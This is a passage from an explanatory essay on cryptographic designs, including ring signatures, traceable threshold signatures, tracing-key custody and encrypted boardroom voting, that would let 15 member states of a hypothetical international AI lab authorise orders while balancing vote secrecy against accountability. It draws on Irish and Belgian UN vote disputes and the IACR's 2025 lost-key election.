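The signer attaches one number to each state's public key, and the 15 numbers must multiply to a fixed public value. Nobody knows the exponent of that value, which is the power of the base number g that equals it. For each state, the signer then proves that it knows either the exponent of the attached number or that state's secret key. It chooses the numbers for the other 14 states as powers of g, so it knows their exponents. The fixed product then determines the number for its own state. The signer cannot know that number's exponent, so it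 has to use its secret key for that proof. All 15 proofs look alike, so a reader cannot tell which one relied on a key.

A threshold ring signature shows that enough members of the ring signed. If the lab just collected nine ring signatures, one state could have produced all nine. To detect this, each signer raises a number derived from the order to the power of its secret key and attaches the result as a tag. If a state signs the same order twice, the tags match and the machine counts only one signature. A state's tags on different orders look unrelated, so nobody can use them to assemble its voting record.

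A state can also recompute its own tag for any order and check whether it appears among the signatures. If the tag appears and the state never approved the order, someone has stolen its key.

Munch-Hansen, Orlandi and Yakoubov (2020) argue in *Stronger Notions and a More Efficient Construction of Threshold Ring Signatures* that signers should be anonymous even to each other, since otherwise a single insider could expose the others. They require a scheme in which signers do not have to exchange messages, because truly anonymous interaction is often difficult or impossible. FROST would not meet this requirement because its signers exchange messages in two rounds.

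Ring signatures require little computation for a group of 15. Aranha and colleagues produced one for 2,048 members in 0.45 seconds on a desktop processor. On a 256-bit curve, a compact ring signature with a tag for 15 members needs 17 values of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes. Nine of them would total about 4.9 kilobytes, compared with 48 bytes for a BLS threshold signature. The machine would also have to check all nine separately, a drawback Mazumdar and Ruj accept in their own design.

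A more serious drawback is that only the machine's software enforces the threshold, as with accountable signatures. Ring signatures also cannot decrypt anything. If the lab divided a decryption key as well, whoever combined the decryption shares could learn who had supplied them.

The states would also have to deliver their signatures anonymously, because an embassy's network address could identify the signer even if the ring signature did not. *Handel* (2019), which describes a system for collecting signatures from large groups, offers two remedies. The signers can send their messages through an anonymity network that conceals their addresses. They can also use ring signatures to register a new public key for each old one, so that nobody can link the new keys to the originals. But if the lab's members kept the same new keys for years, each would build up a voting record under a pseudonym,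 and one mistake could link the whole record to that member.

Timing can also expose a signer. According to an abstract posted by the IACR (2022), an earlier definition of anonymity for schemes of this type covered only observers who see the final signature, not those who watch each contribution appear on a public board. If the ninth signature appeared just after one delegation had phoned its capital, the other delegations could guess whose it was. The lab could require all 15 states to send an encrypted message of the same length at the same time, whether it contained a signature or a blank, and have servers shuffle the messages before anyone opened them. The system would then be much more complicated than a show of hands, and few delegates could check it themselves.

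### Answering to parliament

All of this makes it easier for a government to avoid responsibility for what it approved. Defenders of secrecy can reply that a government answers mainly to its own parliament, and can tell parliament how it voted without telling anyone else. Keeping the vote secret from other states protects the government from pressure. The case for secret ballots does not require hiding the vote from the government's own citizens, which shields it from the people it is supposed to represent.

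Flanagan refused to tell either Ireland's parliament or its cabinet how the country had voted on Saudi Arabia. He told the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, that "We do not publicly disclose our voting intentions or our voting decisions", according to The Irish Times' *Flanagan refuses to disclose Saudi Arabia vote despite Alliance call*. An opposition speaker quoted in UN Watch's *Outraged Irish MPs* asked why "we in Ireland are not trusted with that information" and noted that Ireland's abstention on a UN inquiry into Gaza had been public. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported another member's complaint that Flanagan was hiding behind "a spurious precedent". The transport minister, Shane Ross, asked about the vote at a government meeting and Flanagan refused to tell him, according to The Irish Times' *Shane Ross says ‘compromise’ reached after Saudi UN vote row*.

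Such caution has a practical reason: foreign embassies hear anything a minister says in an open parliament the same day, and a cabinet can leak. But if that justifies saying nothing to either, the reply that governments answer to their parliaments is much weaker.

Belgium did disclose how it voted on Saudi Arabia's election to the UN women's rights body, though not at first. On 26 April 2017 its foreign minister, Didier Reynders, told a parliamentary committee that Belgium did not, as a rule, comment publicly on secret votes. According to the translation in UN Watch's *Belgian FM defends election of Saudi Arabia to U.N. women's rights body* (2017), he added that Belgium was "in no way pleased" with the result and would not have chosen Saudi Arabia if the seats had been contested. A listener could easily have concluded that Belgium had not supported the Saudis. The next day the prime minister,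 Charles Michel, told parliament that it had. According to Associated Press' *Belgium sorry it helped get Saudi Arabia on UN rights panel* (2017), he said that he regretted the vote and that a diplomat had been forced to decide hastily without proper consultation.

Reynders first said that he did not know about the vote. VRT NWS's *Foreign Minister in eye of storm after controversial Women's Rights vote* reports that his ministry had been informed, and that he then said the news had not reached him personally. The Belgian parliament learned how the country had voted because the prime minister chose to say so, and it had no record to check either man's account against.

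Belgium's openness is also a poor test of Ireland's warning about damaged relations, because Michel revealed a vote for Saudi Arabia. A government that revealed a vote against it would have had more to fear.

If the example lab used a private threshold signature, a member state's parliament would be in the same position as Belgium's and could not use the signature to check a minister's claim to have refused a request. The minister might be able to prove a yes vote by producing the state's partial signature, but the same proof would also convince a foreign power that had paid for the vote.

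To settle their dispute, Irish ministers agreed, according to Ross, to tell the cabinet in advance about any similarly sensitive UN vote. A parliament could go further and require the government to consult a closed committee before using its key share. A national auditor could then inspect the log of the device that holds the share to check that the government had followed the committee's decision. This would work only if the ministry could not alter the log and the committee kept what it learned secret.

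## The case for secrecy that can be lifted later

The lab could keep every vote private unless an authorization turned out to be harmful or disputed, and only then reveal which states had approved it. This could serve governments that fear retaliation, because they need secrecy most in the months after a vote. It could also serve the owners of a hospital network wrecked by a test, because they don't need the names of those states until the damage is done.

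Ministers would know that a disaster could expose their country's vote for a reckless test, but they could expect a vote for a sound test to stay hidden, even if a powerful neighbour disliked the test. The neighbour's threat to retaliate would still have some influence. If a government saw a one in ten chance of exposure, and exposure would cost it a trade deal worth $1 billion, the threat would matter about as much as a certain loss of $100 million. The compromise therefore depends heavily on who can lift the secrecy and when.

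TAPS, a type of signature that Boneh and Komlo introduced in 2022, provides the cryptography for secrecy that can be lifted later. They had ordinary organizations in mind. If several trustees must sign each transfer of an organization's digital assets, the organization can hide their names from the public and still find out who signed a fraudulent transfer. Tracing can also expose a stolen key, as an accountable signature does, but only if somebody traces the order forged with it.

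### How a TAPS works

A TAPS consists of five algorithms. In the example lab, they would work as follows:

1. KeyGen takes the number of states, 15, and the threshold, nine. It produces a public key, a signing key for each state, a secret key for the combiner, and the tracing key.
2. Sign lets a state apply its signing key to an order, which produces a partial signature.
3. Combine lets the combiner turn nine partial signatures into one finished signature, using its own secret key.
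4. Verify lets anyone with the public key check the finished signature.
5. Trace lets the holder of the tracing key recover the names of the nine states, or reports that it has failed.

In Boneh and Komlo's constructions, each state has a separate key, as with an accountable signature, so the lab could use a TAPS to authorize orders but not to encrypt the weights. The signers, the combiner and the tracer can run KeyGen together, so no central party learns all the secrets.

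In a TAPS, the signature itself contains the signers' names in encrypted form, and the combiner keeps no records. Boneh and Komlo suggest storing the tracing key in a "safety deposit box" until someone needs it. The combiner knows who signed and could keep a list instead, but nine states could then persuade it to make a signature without recording it, or could delete the entry later.

### Privacy against the public and against signers

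Boneh and Komlo define privacy through a guessing game. An attacker names an order and two possible signing sets, and receives a signature from one of them. It can repeat this for as many orders as it likes, and the signatures always come from the first set it names or always from the second. It can also ask who produced any other signature. The scheme is private if the attacker can do at most negligibly better than chance at guessing whether it was given the first sets' signatures or the second sets'.

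In the version for the public, the attacker has only the public key, and the two sets may differ in size because the scheme also hides the threshold. The lab would not need to hide the threshold, since its treaty would state it. In the version for signers, the attacker holds all 15 signing keys. Even if every member state pooled its keys, they could not use them to work out who had signed an old order.

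Neither version protects a state from the combiner, which sees the partial signatures arrive. States that took part may also recognize the finished signature from the random numbers they used, although at the lab they would know about the order anyway. The signing method determines whether they learn who else signed. In Boneh and Komlo's Schnorr version, a state can compute its partial signature from the product of everyone's random values, so the combiner could keep the list of signers to itself.

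### Why a coalition cannot blame an outsider

The game for accountability gives the attacker much more power. The attacker can control any number of states, receives both the combiner's key and the tracing key, and can ask the remaining states to sign orders of its choice. It wins if it produces a valid signature that the tracer cannot trace, or one that traces to a state that it did not control and that never signed that order. If the scheme is secure, 14 of the 15 states could not frame the fifteenth, even with a corrupt secretariat's help. The same is true of an accountable signature.

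The same game rules out forgery by too small a group. Tracing always returns at least nine names. If eight states could make a valid signature alone, tracing it would name at least one state that had not signed, and the attacker would win.

As with some accountable signatures, the combiner could still leave out a willing state as a favour, but with a TAPS nobody would notice the omission until someone traced the signature.

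### Encrypting an accountable signature

Boneh and Komlo show how to build a TAPS from any accountable signature:

1. The states make an accountable signature on the order.
2. The combiner encrypts this signature so that only the holder of the tracing key can read it.
3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the encrypted text contains a valid accountable signature on this order.
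4. The combiner signs the order, the encrypted text and the proof with its own key.

The published signature consists of the encrypted text, the proof and the combiner's signature. The tracer checks the combiner's signature, decrypts the text and reads the names.

Without the proof, a dishonest combiner could encrypt nonsense, and nobody would find out until the tracer tried to read it. The tracer also refuses anything the combiner has not signed. This prevents an attack in which someone slightly alters the encrypted text, asks for a trace, and learns about the original from the answer.

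The combiner needs a lot of computation to produce a general-purpose proof of this kind. The lab might not need one, because its locked machine could check nine ordinary signatures, encrypt them under the tracing key and store the result. Outsiders would then have to take the word of the machine's builders that the encrypted record was genuine, whereas they could check a proof themselves.

### The Schnorr version for 15 states

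A joint Schnorr signature has two parts, X and y. X is a product of fresh random values and reveals nothing about who signed, so the combiner can publish it and encrypt only y. Boneh and Komlo use ElGamal encryption for this.

In the earlier example with remainders after division by 23, States 1 and 2 had the public keys 8 and 13 and made the signature (4, 9), with the challenge 4. Suppose the tracing key is 8, so its public partner is 2⁸ = 256, which leaves 3. The combiner picks a random number, 4, and computes two values:

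- 2⁴ = 16.
- 2⁹ × 3⁴, where 2⁹ leaves 6 and 3⁴ leaves 12. Their product is 72, which leaves 3.

The combiner publishes (16, 3) in place of the 9. To trace the signature, the tracer raises 16 to the power of its key, 8, which gives 12 modulo 23, and then divides 3 by 12. The answer is 6, because 6 × 12 = 72, which is 3 modulo 23.

The tracer now has 2ʸ, though not y itself. For each possible pair of signers, it multiplies their public keys, raises the product to the power of the challenge, multiplies by X, and compares the result with 2ʸ. States 1 and 2 give 6, States 1 and 3 give 2, and States 2 and 3 give 18. Only 6 matches 2ʸ, so States 1 and 2 must have signed. The example lab has 5,005 possible groups of nine, which an ordinary computer could test in seconds.

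The combiner must prove that the encrypted y belongs to a valid signature by the states it has counted, and that it has counted exactly nine. It must also prove that it counted each state once or not at all. Otherwise a single state could count itself nine times and pass for a full signing set.

In the simpler of Boneh and Komlo's two forms of the proof, a signature for n members contains n + 4 group elements, which are points on a curve, and 2n + 5 scalars, which are ordinary numbers. For n = 15, that makes 19 group elements and 35 scalars, which take up 1,728 bytes at 32 bytes each. The combiner's own signature would add 64 bytes if it were also a Schnorr signature. Nine signatures that name the states take up 576 bytes, so secrecy roughly triples the size, which is no obstacle for a lab that makes a few decisions a week.

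The lab would have no use for the second form, which is based on a proof system called Bulletproofs. It makes signatures about 40 times shorter for large groups, but the tracer must do about a million operations for every 40 members.

### How small a traceable signature can be

Any fully traceable signature must contain enough information to identify the set of members who signed. Fifteen states can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different sets. A 14-bit signature has only half that many possible values, so some sets would have to share a signature, and the tracer could not tell them apart. In general, a signature that hides the threshold needs at least n bits, where n is the number of members. If everyone knows that the threshold is nine, only 5,005 sets are possible and 13 bits could distinguish them. The limit matters for large networks, since a signature for 100,000 members would need at least 12.5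 kilobytes.

Boneh and Komlo therefore suggest a weaker property, quorum confirmation. The tracer enters a suspected signing set and learns only whether that set produced the signature. The signature no longer has to encode the set, so its size need not grow with the number of members.

Quorum confirmation offers a small group almost no extra privacy, because a tracer could try each of the 5,005 possible groups until the answer was yes. In the variant with five veto holders, it would have to try at most 210, because those five must have signed and only the other four signers are unknown. Quorum confirmation would limit what the lab's tracer learned only if someone else controlled how many guesses it could make.

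### Who holds the tracing key

If the lab published the tracing key, its signatures would work like accountable ones, and if it destroyed the key, they would stay private for good. Between these extremes, Boneh and Komlo leave custody of the key to the organization. Governments would then argue about the rule for unmasking signers: who may request a trace, what counts as harm, and who sees the names.

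The secretariat could respond fastest, and if it also acted as the combiner, it would already know the votes. But a tracing key opens every signature made under it, and a TAPS doesn't record when the key is used, so an official who copied it could read years of votes undetected. The lab could limit the damage by using a new tracing key each year.

A tracer could also lie about the result. The accountability game covers forged signatures but not a tracer who misreports what an honest trace found. *PLATRS* (2026), a ring signature design, requires its single tracing authority to publish a proof that it decrypted correctly, so anyone can check its verdict. The Schnorr TAPS could include a similar proof with standard methods, and the lab should insist on it. Without that proof, if an accused state disputed a trace, others could not verify whether the state or the tracer was right.

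A court would be more independent than a secretariat, but that would help only if the treaty let the right parties bring a case. A non-member state whose hospitals suffered might have no right to bring one. Even if it could, it would probably have to prove that the lab's order caused the damage, using records that the lab kept secret. And if the judges required proof of wrongdoing before identifying anyone, they might never get the names that could help prove it.

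The third option is for the states to hold shares of the tracing key, with a separate threshold for using it. With ElGamal encryption, each state can apply its share to one published signature, and the combined results reveal only who signed that order. The states never have to assemble the key, so a dispute over one test need not expose the votes on other orders. The table shows how the tracing threshold shifts power after nine of the 15 states have signed an order.

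| Shares needed to trace | Signers who must help the six non-signers | States that can block a trace by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 | 6 | 4 |

If six states were enough to trace the signers, those that had refused an order could unmask its supporters after every vote, which would leave supporters little protection. With a threshold of seven, at least one signer would have to help, perhaps because it regretted the decision or wanted to share the blame. With 12, any four signers could block a trace after a disaster by refusing to help. Seven looks best for an order that needs nine signatures. But if 12 states had signed the release of a model, only three would not have signed, so a trace would need help from at least four signers.

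States also vote by key share on whether to unmask the signers, so they face the same choice between secrecy and accountability. If they can see who refuses to help with a trace, they will suspect the refusers of having signed the order. If refusals are secret, governments can publicly promise to cooperate and then withhold their shares. A state under threat would also have to estimate whether its powerful neighbour could gather seven shares.

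Parliaments may have a simpler option. In one extension of the Schnorr scheme, the signature contains a yes or no for each state, each encrypted under its own key. Boneh and Komlo use these keys together to speed up tracing. The lab could instead give each parliament the key for its own country. The parliament could then check whether its government's partial signature had been used, without learning about the other 14 states. Boneh and Komlo do not propose this. The drawback is that anyone else who obtained the key could check that country's votes too.

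### Requiring witnesses for each trace

Two later schemes make it harder for a tracer to act alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, object that TAPS relies on one combiner and one tracer, assumes that both are honest, and lets the tracer open any signature without approval. They compare tracing to freezing a company's assets, which several authorities should have to approve. Their scheme, DeTAPS, works as follows:

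1. The signers choose a group of notaries and send their encrypted partial signatures to a blockchain run by authorized organizations.
2. The blockchain selects one of its computers as the combiner. The computer does the work inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that is meant to hide its contents even from the computer's owner.
3. The enclave encrypts the joint signature so that the notaries must cooperate to open it. It also proves that they come from an approved list, without naming them.
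4. If someone calls for a trace, each notary uses a secret key to search for signatures assigned to it, and supplies a partial decryption if it agrees.
5. An enclave on another computer combines these parts and recovers the names.

No single organization can trace a vote in this design, and the combiner's owner does not learn the votes. However, the enclaves rely on Intel's SGX, so governments that do not trust each other would have to trust one American chip company. Researchers have also extracted secrets from SGX enclaves several times.

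*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme, HiTAPS, that uses neither the blockchain nor the enclaves. The signers secretly choose witnesses who must approve each trace. The combiner computes a tag for each witness from the order and a secret it shares with that witness, then posts the tag on a public board. When someone requests a trace, the witnesses look for their tags, decide whether the case justifies it and, if so, send partial decryptions to the tracer. On a laptop processor, combining a signature from five signers took 217 milliseconds, and tracing one with five witnesses took 370 milliseconds.

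Secret witnesses are hard to bribe or threaten because outsiders don't know who they are. Li and colleagues assume that the combiner never learns the witnesses' identities, but they also have the combiner decrypt the list of witnesses to prepare their tags. A secretariat acting as combiner would therefore know whom to bribe or threaten.

Both schemes let the signers choose who will decide whether to expose them. A company may be able to accept this, but nine states that had approved a dangerous test would have an incentive to pick witnesses unlikely to expose them. The lab's treaty could instead name a permanent panel, or let the states that did not approve the test choose some of the witnesses.

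### Successors and quantum computers

Unlike a private threshold signature, a TAPS signature contains the signers' names in encrypted form, and anyone can save a copy. If someone later breaks the encryption, every vote in the archive becomes public, regardless of the treaty's rules on unmasking. The Schnorr version relies on the kind of elliptic curves whose strength came into doubt in December 2026. The lab could reduce the danger by keeping the full signatures inside the locked machine and publishing only the orders, but outsiders could no longer check the signatures.

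Lattices, the mathematical structures behind most encryption designed to resist quantum computers, offer a replacement. The first TAPS built on them dates from 2024, and its signatures are about 42 kilobytes for 32 members. That is about 25 times as large as a Schnorr TAPS signature for the lab's 15 members, but small enough to email. *PLATRS*, from November 2026, also uses lattices, but each of its signatures hides a single signer, so the lab would have to collect nine of them. It also mentions lattice schemes with message-dependent opening, in which the tracer needs a token from a second authority for each message. This would suit the lab well, because a court could issue a token for one disputed order and leave the rest of the archive closed.

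Another successor, *多重宇宙下具有隐私和责任的阈值签名方案* ("A threshold signature scheme with privacy and accountability in the multiverse"), is designed for a different setting, the services that report prices to financial software on blockchains. These services need anonymity because less reputable ones may attack the more reputable ones, and accountability because the reported prices are often wrong. The scheme uses BLS signatures, an approach Boneh and Komlo had left for future work.

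Recent work on tracing leaked decryption keys also moves away from a single keyholder. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) lets a threshold of parties trace sold key shares together, and anyone can verify the result. *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2026) describes a single tracing authority as an undesirable point of failure and lets anyone trace a pirate decoder, using methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Public tracing is harmless there because honest members never build such decoders, but letting anyone trace votes would make the votes public.

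A scheme can also do without a tracer by unmasking signers automatically. An abstract posted by IACR (2025) describes Tetris, a threshold ring signature that hides its signers but reveals the identity of any signer who signs two different messages within the protocol. The unmasking needs no one's approval, and no one can prevent it. The lab could use this to catch a state that approved two conflicting orders, but cryptography cannot detect that a test has damaged a hospital, so that kind of harm would not trigger the unmasking.

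### Disclosure on a fixed date

A treaty can avoid arguments over what counts as harm by revealing every vote after a set number of years. The US Federal Reserve similarly publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. With a TAPS, the lab could use a new tracing key each year and publish each key 20 years later. Everyone could then read that year's votes, while later votes stayed secret. Li and colleagues briefly mention a related idea of waiting and revealing a batch of signing sets at once.

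The states would still have to keep their promise. If they held the old key in shares, enough of them could refuse to use it when the date came. If one archivist held it, he could lose it or leak it early. Time-lock encryption is meant to remove this discretion. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed encrypting a message so that opening it requires a long calculation that many computers working together cannot speed up. The solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by a large number N. Whoever sets the puzzle knows the prime factors of N and can use them to compute the answer quickly.

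But the delay is hard to predict. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Someone with a quantum computer large enough to factor N could skip the squaring.

Another kind of time lock relies on a network of independent organizations that jointly publish a threshold signature at regular intervals. Anyone can encrypt a file so that the signature due at a chosen moment will unlock it. The timing is exact, but only if the network is still running in 20 years and too few members collude to produce the signature early. A time lock can't be extended, even if revealing an old vote on the chosen date would endanger someone.

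A longer delay gives the governments that vote more protection but makes them less accountable. After 20 years, most of the ministers who voted will have left office, and a threat to punish their successors may not be credible. But the injured country will have waited 20 years for the names, and voters will no longer be able to remove the people responsible. A delay of five years would preserve more accountability but offer little protection against a neighbour whose ruler expects to stay in power for decades. The lab could combine a long delay with a tracing key that seven states can use earlier, although a threatened government would then have to worry about both early tracing and the eventual disclosure.

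A fixed date for opening the record also helps vote buyers, who can promise to pay once it opens. Few ministers would sell a vote for money that arrives in 20 years, but an offer to pay in five might be tempting.

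## The case for separating the ballot from the key

In all the designs so far, a state votes by using its key share, so the lab's choice of signature type also determines who learns the votes. The lab could avoid this by holding a separate secret ballot. If at least nine of the 15 states voted for a test, keyholders would use their shares to authorize it. The treaty would require them to do so whatever they thought of the test, much as an election official must certify a winner he voted against.

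The keyholders could use an accountable signature without exposing anyone's vote, because the signature would show only who carried out the decision. A state that had voted no might well sign the order. The treaty could also appoint judges or national laboratories as keyholders instead of the member states.

A ballot also lets a state vote no, and nobody would mistake a lost key share for a vote against.

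The states could vote on paper, but the lab's locked machine cannot inspect a paper ballot, so it would have to rely on whoever reported the count. With an encrypted ballot, both the machine and outsiders can check the result themselves. Ordinary paper can also fail to keep votes secret in a small group. *Boardroom Voting* (2020) gives the example of a left-handed voter who made distinctive backward checks in red ink. It describes a method for small meetings that needs no computers and uses ballots that voters fold to hide which choice they marked.

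### Counting votes without opening them

The usual method for a yes-or-no vote is exponential ElGamal, a form of the encryption that Boneh and Komlo use in their Schnorr TAPS. It puts each vote in an exponent, so multiplying the encrypted votes adds the votes inside them. A group of trustees holds the key that decrypts the count. They may be different people from the keyholders who authorize the test.

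Suppose five states vote, using powers of 2 and remainders after division by 23, as before. Three trustees pick the secrets 2, 4 and 3. They publish 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16 and 2³ = 8. The product of these numbers is 512, which leaves a remainder of 6, and this remainder is the election's public key, K. The matching secret key is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but no trustee learns it.

Each state sets v to 1 for yes or 0 for no, picks a random number r, and publishes the pair (2ʳ, Kʳ × 2ᵛ).

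| State | Vote (secret) | r (secret) | Encrypted vote (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3 | (8, 18) |
| 2 | No | 5 | (9, 2) |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | (2, 12) |
| 4 | Yes | 7 | (13, 6) |
| 5 | No | 4 | (16, 8) |

Anyone can multiply the first numbers of the five pairs to get 6, and the second numbers to get 13. The pair (6, 13) encrypts the total. The three trustees each raise 6 to the power of their own secret and get 13, 8 and 9, whose product leaves 16. Dividing 13 by 16 gives 8, because 8 × 16 = 128, which leaves 13. Since 8 is 2³, three states voted yes.

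With numbers as large as those used in practice, nobody can work out an arbitrary exponent, but 15 states can produce only 16 different totals, so a computer can try them all immediately.

### Stopping false ballots

State 1 could cheat by encrypting 3 instead of 1, which would count as three yes votes, or −2, which would cancel two. To prevent this, each state must prove that its ballot contains either 0 or 1, without showing which. *A Smart Contract for Boardroom Voting with Maximum Voter Privacy* (McCorry, Shahandashti and Hao, 2017) uses a standard proof of this kind.

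In an ordinary proof of this type, the state commits to random values, receives a challenge, and computes a reply that requires knowing r. If it knew the challenge beforehand, it could make up a reply and work backward to commitments that fit, without knowing r. The state makes two proofs, one that its vote is 0 and one that it is 1. For the false claim, it chooses the challenge itself and works backward. But the two challenges must add up to a hash of the ballot and all the commitments, so it cannot also choose the other challenge, and it needs r to complete the proof of the true claim. Both proofs pass the check, and a reader cannot tell which one is faked.

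The hash should also include the state's name. Otherwise State 5 could copy State 1's ballot and proof, and so cast the same vote without knowing what it was. Trustees must also prove that they used the secrets behind their published keys, because a trustee who used a different secret could change the total.

### What the trustees could read

The three trustees could open a single ballot the same way they open the total. State 1's ballot is (8, 18). If they apply their secrets to the 8, they get 18, 2 and 6, whose product leaves a remainder of 9. Dividing 18 by 9 gives 2, or 2¹, so State 1 voted yes. The ballot stays secret only while too few trustees are willing to do this.

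Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira write in *REACTIVE* that this safeguard is often weak in real elections. In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in 2022. They used devices and software that others gave them, and the election administrator kept the devices in a safe with copies of the keys on thumb drives. Benaloh and colleagues say that little prevents an authority from asking such trustees for extra decryptions, and that probably no one would notice.

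Governments could do better as trustees, since they can bring their own experts, computers and software, but they also have stronger motives to look at individual ballots. If the 15 member states were the trustees and any nine could decrypt, nine allies could see how the other six voted. If all 15 had to take part, nobody could open a state's ballot without that state's help, but any one state could prevent the count.

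The trustees also have to create their keys safely. Benaloh and colleagues found that one of the few published protocols for doing this in elections with an adjustable threshold is insecure if most trustees are dishonest. A dishonest trustee can choose its values last and learn the whole secret key, much as State 3 did with its false public key in the earlier example. The voting system Belenios cites that protocol but avoids the flaw by requiring an additional proof from each trustee.

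As with a TAPS, anyone who saved the published ballots could read every vote if the encryption later failed. Some voting systems avoid this by publishing only commitments that are equally consistent with a yes or a no, and privately sending the trustees the information needed to count them.

### The election that nobody could count

The cryptographers' association IACR could not count the votes in its 2025 election because one of its three trustees had lost his key. According to IACR's statement of 21 November 2025, the three members of the election committee had acted as independent trustees under its bylaws. Heise online reported that Moti Yung had lost the key and that the election was for seven positions.

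In the five-state example, if the third trustee lost his secret, the other two could not finish. They could combine their results, 13 and 8, to get 12, but they would still need his 9 to reach the total. With realistic numbers, they could not work out his result from his public key.

IACR started a new election the same day, with the same candidates and list of eligible members. Voting was to run until 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association lowered the threshold to two of the three trustees and promised them a written procedure to follow before and during the election. The rerun evidently succeeded, since the IACR board page lists Allison Bishop as president for 2026 to 2028.

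Requiring every trustee to take part had a practical advantage, because each one creates a key alone, with a program short enough for an expert to read on the spot. An adjustable threshold requires the trustees to exchange secret shares over several rounds, and Benaloh and colleagues think even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing the code for this during the ceremony. They describe a simple alternative for three trustees, who sit around a table and each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys.

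A commenter on Schneier's post suggested having five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt, so that two could not collude to do it. The association could then lose two keys and still count the votes.

The lab could create a new election key for each ballot, so that a lost share would spoil only that vote and the lab could still hold others. But a rerun would do more harm at the lab than in a professional association. A trustee whose side was losing could force one by pretending to have lost their key share, and a powerful state would have another month to pressure the voters.

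### Voting without trustees

In a "boardroom" protocol, the voters count the votes themselves. Aggelos Kiayias and Moti Yung, the same Yung who lost his key in 2025, introduced the first protocol of this kind. Hao, Ryan and Zieliński (2010) made the method considerably more efficient in *Anonymous voting by two-round public discussion*. *How to vote anonymously under ubiquitous surveillance* introduces Hao's version with a story about delegates to a galactic senate who want to vote against a vengeful chancellor who records everything they say. The delegates trust nobody and can communicate only in public.

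Each state masks its vote with a number that the other states' masks will cancel:

1. Each state picks a secret x and publishes 2ˣ, with a proof that it knows x. Suppose three states pick 3, 5 and 2. They publish 8, 9 and 4.
2. Each state multiplies together the published numbers of the states before it on the list and divides by those of the states after it. State 1 gets 1 ÷ (9 × 4), which leaves 16. State 2 gets 8 ÷ 4 = 2, and State 3 gets 8 × 9, which leaves 3.
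3. Each state raises this result to the power of its own secret, which gives its mask. It multiplies the mask by 2 if it votes yes, and publishes the answer with a proof that its vote is 0 or 1. If States 1 and 3 vote yes and State 2 votes no, they publish 4, 9 and 18.

The product of 4, 9 and 18 leaves 4, or 2², so two states voted yes. The masks cancel because the product of any two states' secrets appears in both states' masks with opposite signs. For States 1 and 2, it has a minus sign in State 1's mask and a plus sign in State 2's.

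Anyone can compute this sum, including people who did not vote. Uncovering one state's vote from the published numbers would require all the other voters to collude. No system that announces the total can prevent this, since 14 states can always pool their votes and subtract them from the total to find the fifteenth state's vote.

McCorry and colleagues ran the protocol on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain with 40 simulated voters, at an estimated $0.73 per voter. The computers that maintain the blockchain checked each proof and rejected any invalid vote, which prevents cheating rather than just detecting it. Block size limits restricted the system to about 50 voters, which is more than enough for the lab.

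But the last state to vote can work out the result before anyone else. It might find that eight states had voted yes and its own vote would decide the result. McCorry and colleagues have all the voters first publish a hash of their masked votes, so that nobody can change a vote after seeing the others. Alternatively, an administrator can join as an extra participant and reveal its secret only once everyone has voted, since nobody can compute the total without it. At the lab, the locked machine could be that participant, although the states would have to trust it not to help the last voter.

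Neither remedy works if a state stops participating. Every state that publishes a number in the first step must also publish a vote, or the masks do not cancel and nobody learns the result. The remaining states can hold a recovery round, but that round fails if another state drops out. McCorry and colleagues require a deposit from voters and refund it when they vote, but a government that cared about the outcome would willingly lose the money. For a lab that needs nine of 15 votes, the protocol would in effect give each of the 15 states a veto.

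*BVOT* (2020) instead assigns prime numbers to the choices, and each voter obtains one by oblivious transfer, a method for picking an item from a list without the sender learning which. The voters multiply their encrypted primes, and once everyone has voted, they can factor the product to read the tally. This keeps the last voter from seeing the result early, but the lab would still need every voter to finish.

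### Revealing only whether a vote passed

The lab may not want to publish the total, because the total can sometimes expose individual votes. If the lab uses trustees, they can find out whether a vote passed without learning by how much. Suppose three yes votes are enough to pass in the five-state example, and call the unknown total T.

1. The trustees use the encrypted total, (6, 13), to compute encryptions of T − 3, T − 4 and T − 5. They can do this without decrypting anything, by dividing 13 by 2³, 2⁴ and 2⁵. If the vote passed, exactly one of the three hidden numbers is zero.
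2. Each trustee in turn multiplies the hidden numbers by secret random factors, which he does by raising the encrypted pairs to random powers. He then re-encrypts the pairs, shuffles them, and proves that he did it correctly. A hidden zero stays zero, and any other number becomes random.
3. The trustees decrypt all three pairs. If one of the results is 1, which is 2⁰, the vote passed.

The shuffling hides whether the 1 came from T − 3, T − 4 or T − 5, as long as at least one trustee is honest. But if enough trustees collude, they can still decrypt the total or any single ballot. The lab would test seven numbers, from T − 9 to T − 15.

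When a decision requires unanimity, voters don't need trustees. In a protocol that Hao and Piotr Zieliński published in 2006, each voter who approves publishes its mask, and each voter who objects publishes a random number. The product of the published numbers is 1 if nobody objects and a random number otherwise. This protocol would suit the lab's five veto holders. A member could stop the decision by dropping out, but it could already do that by objecting.

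A state that objected could put its real mask back into the product and see whether anyone else had objected. In *PriVeto*, Bag, Azad and Hao present a two-round protocol that hides this information too. The five veto holders would learn only whether the proposal had survived, and a powerful ally of one of them could not be sure which of the five had stopped it.

### Keyholders who disobey the ballot

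If keyholders can refuse to sign, they can block a test that the ballot approved. Suppose the 15 states are also the keyholders, nine must sign, and a test wins exactly nine votes. If the six states that voted no refuse to sign, one more refusal blocks the test. A powerful state that cannot tell who voted for the test can still see who signs, so it can threaten the keyholders instead. They could reply that the treaty requires them to sign, but this works only if refusing would hurt them more than defying the threat.

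Nine keyholders could also authorize a test that had been voted down. An accountable signature would identify them, and the published ballot would prove that they had broken the treaty, but only after they had run the test.

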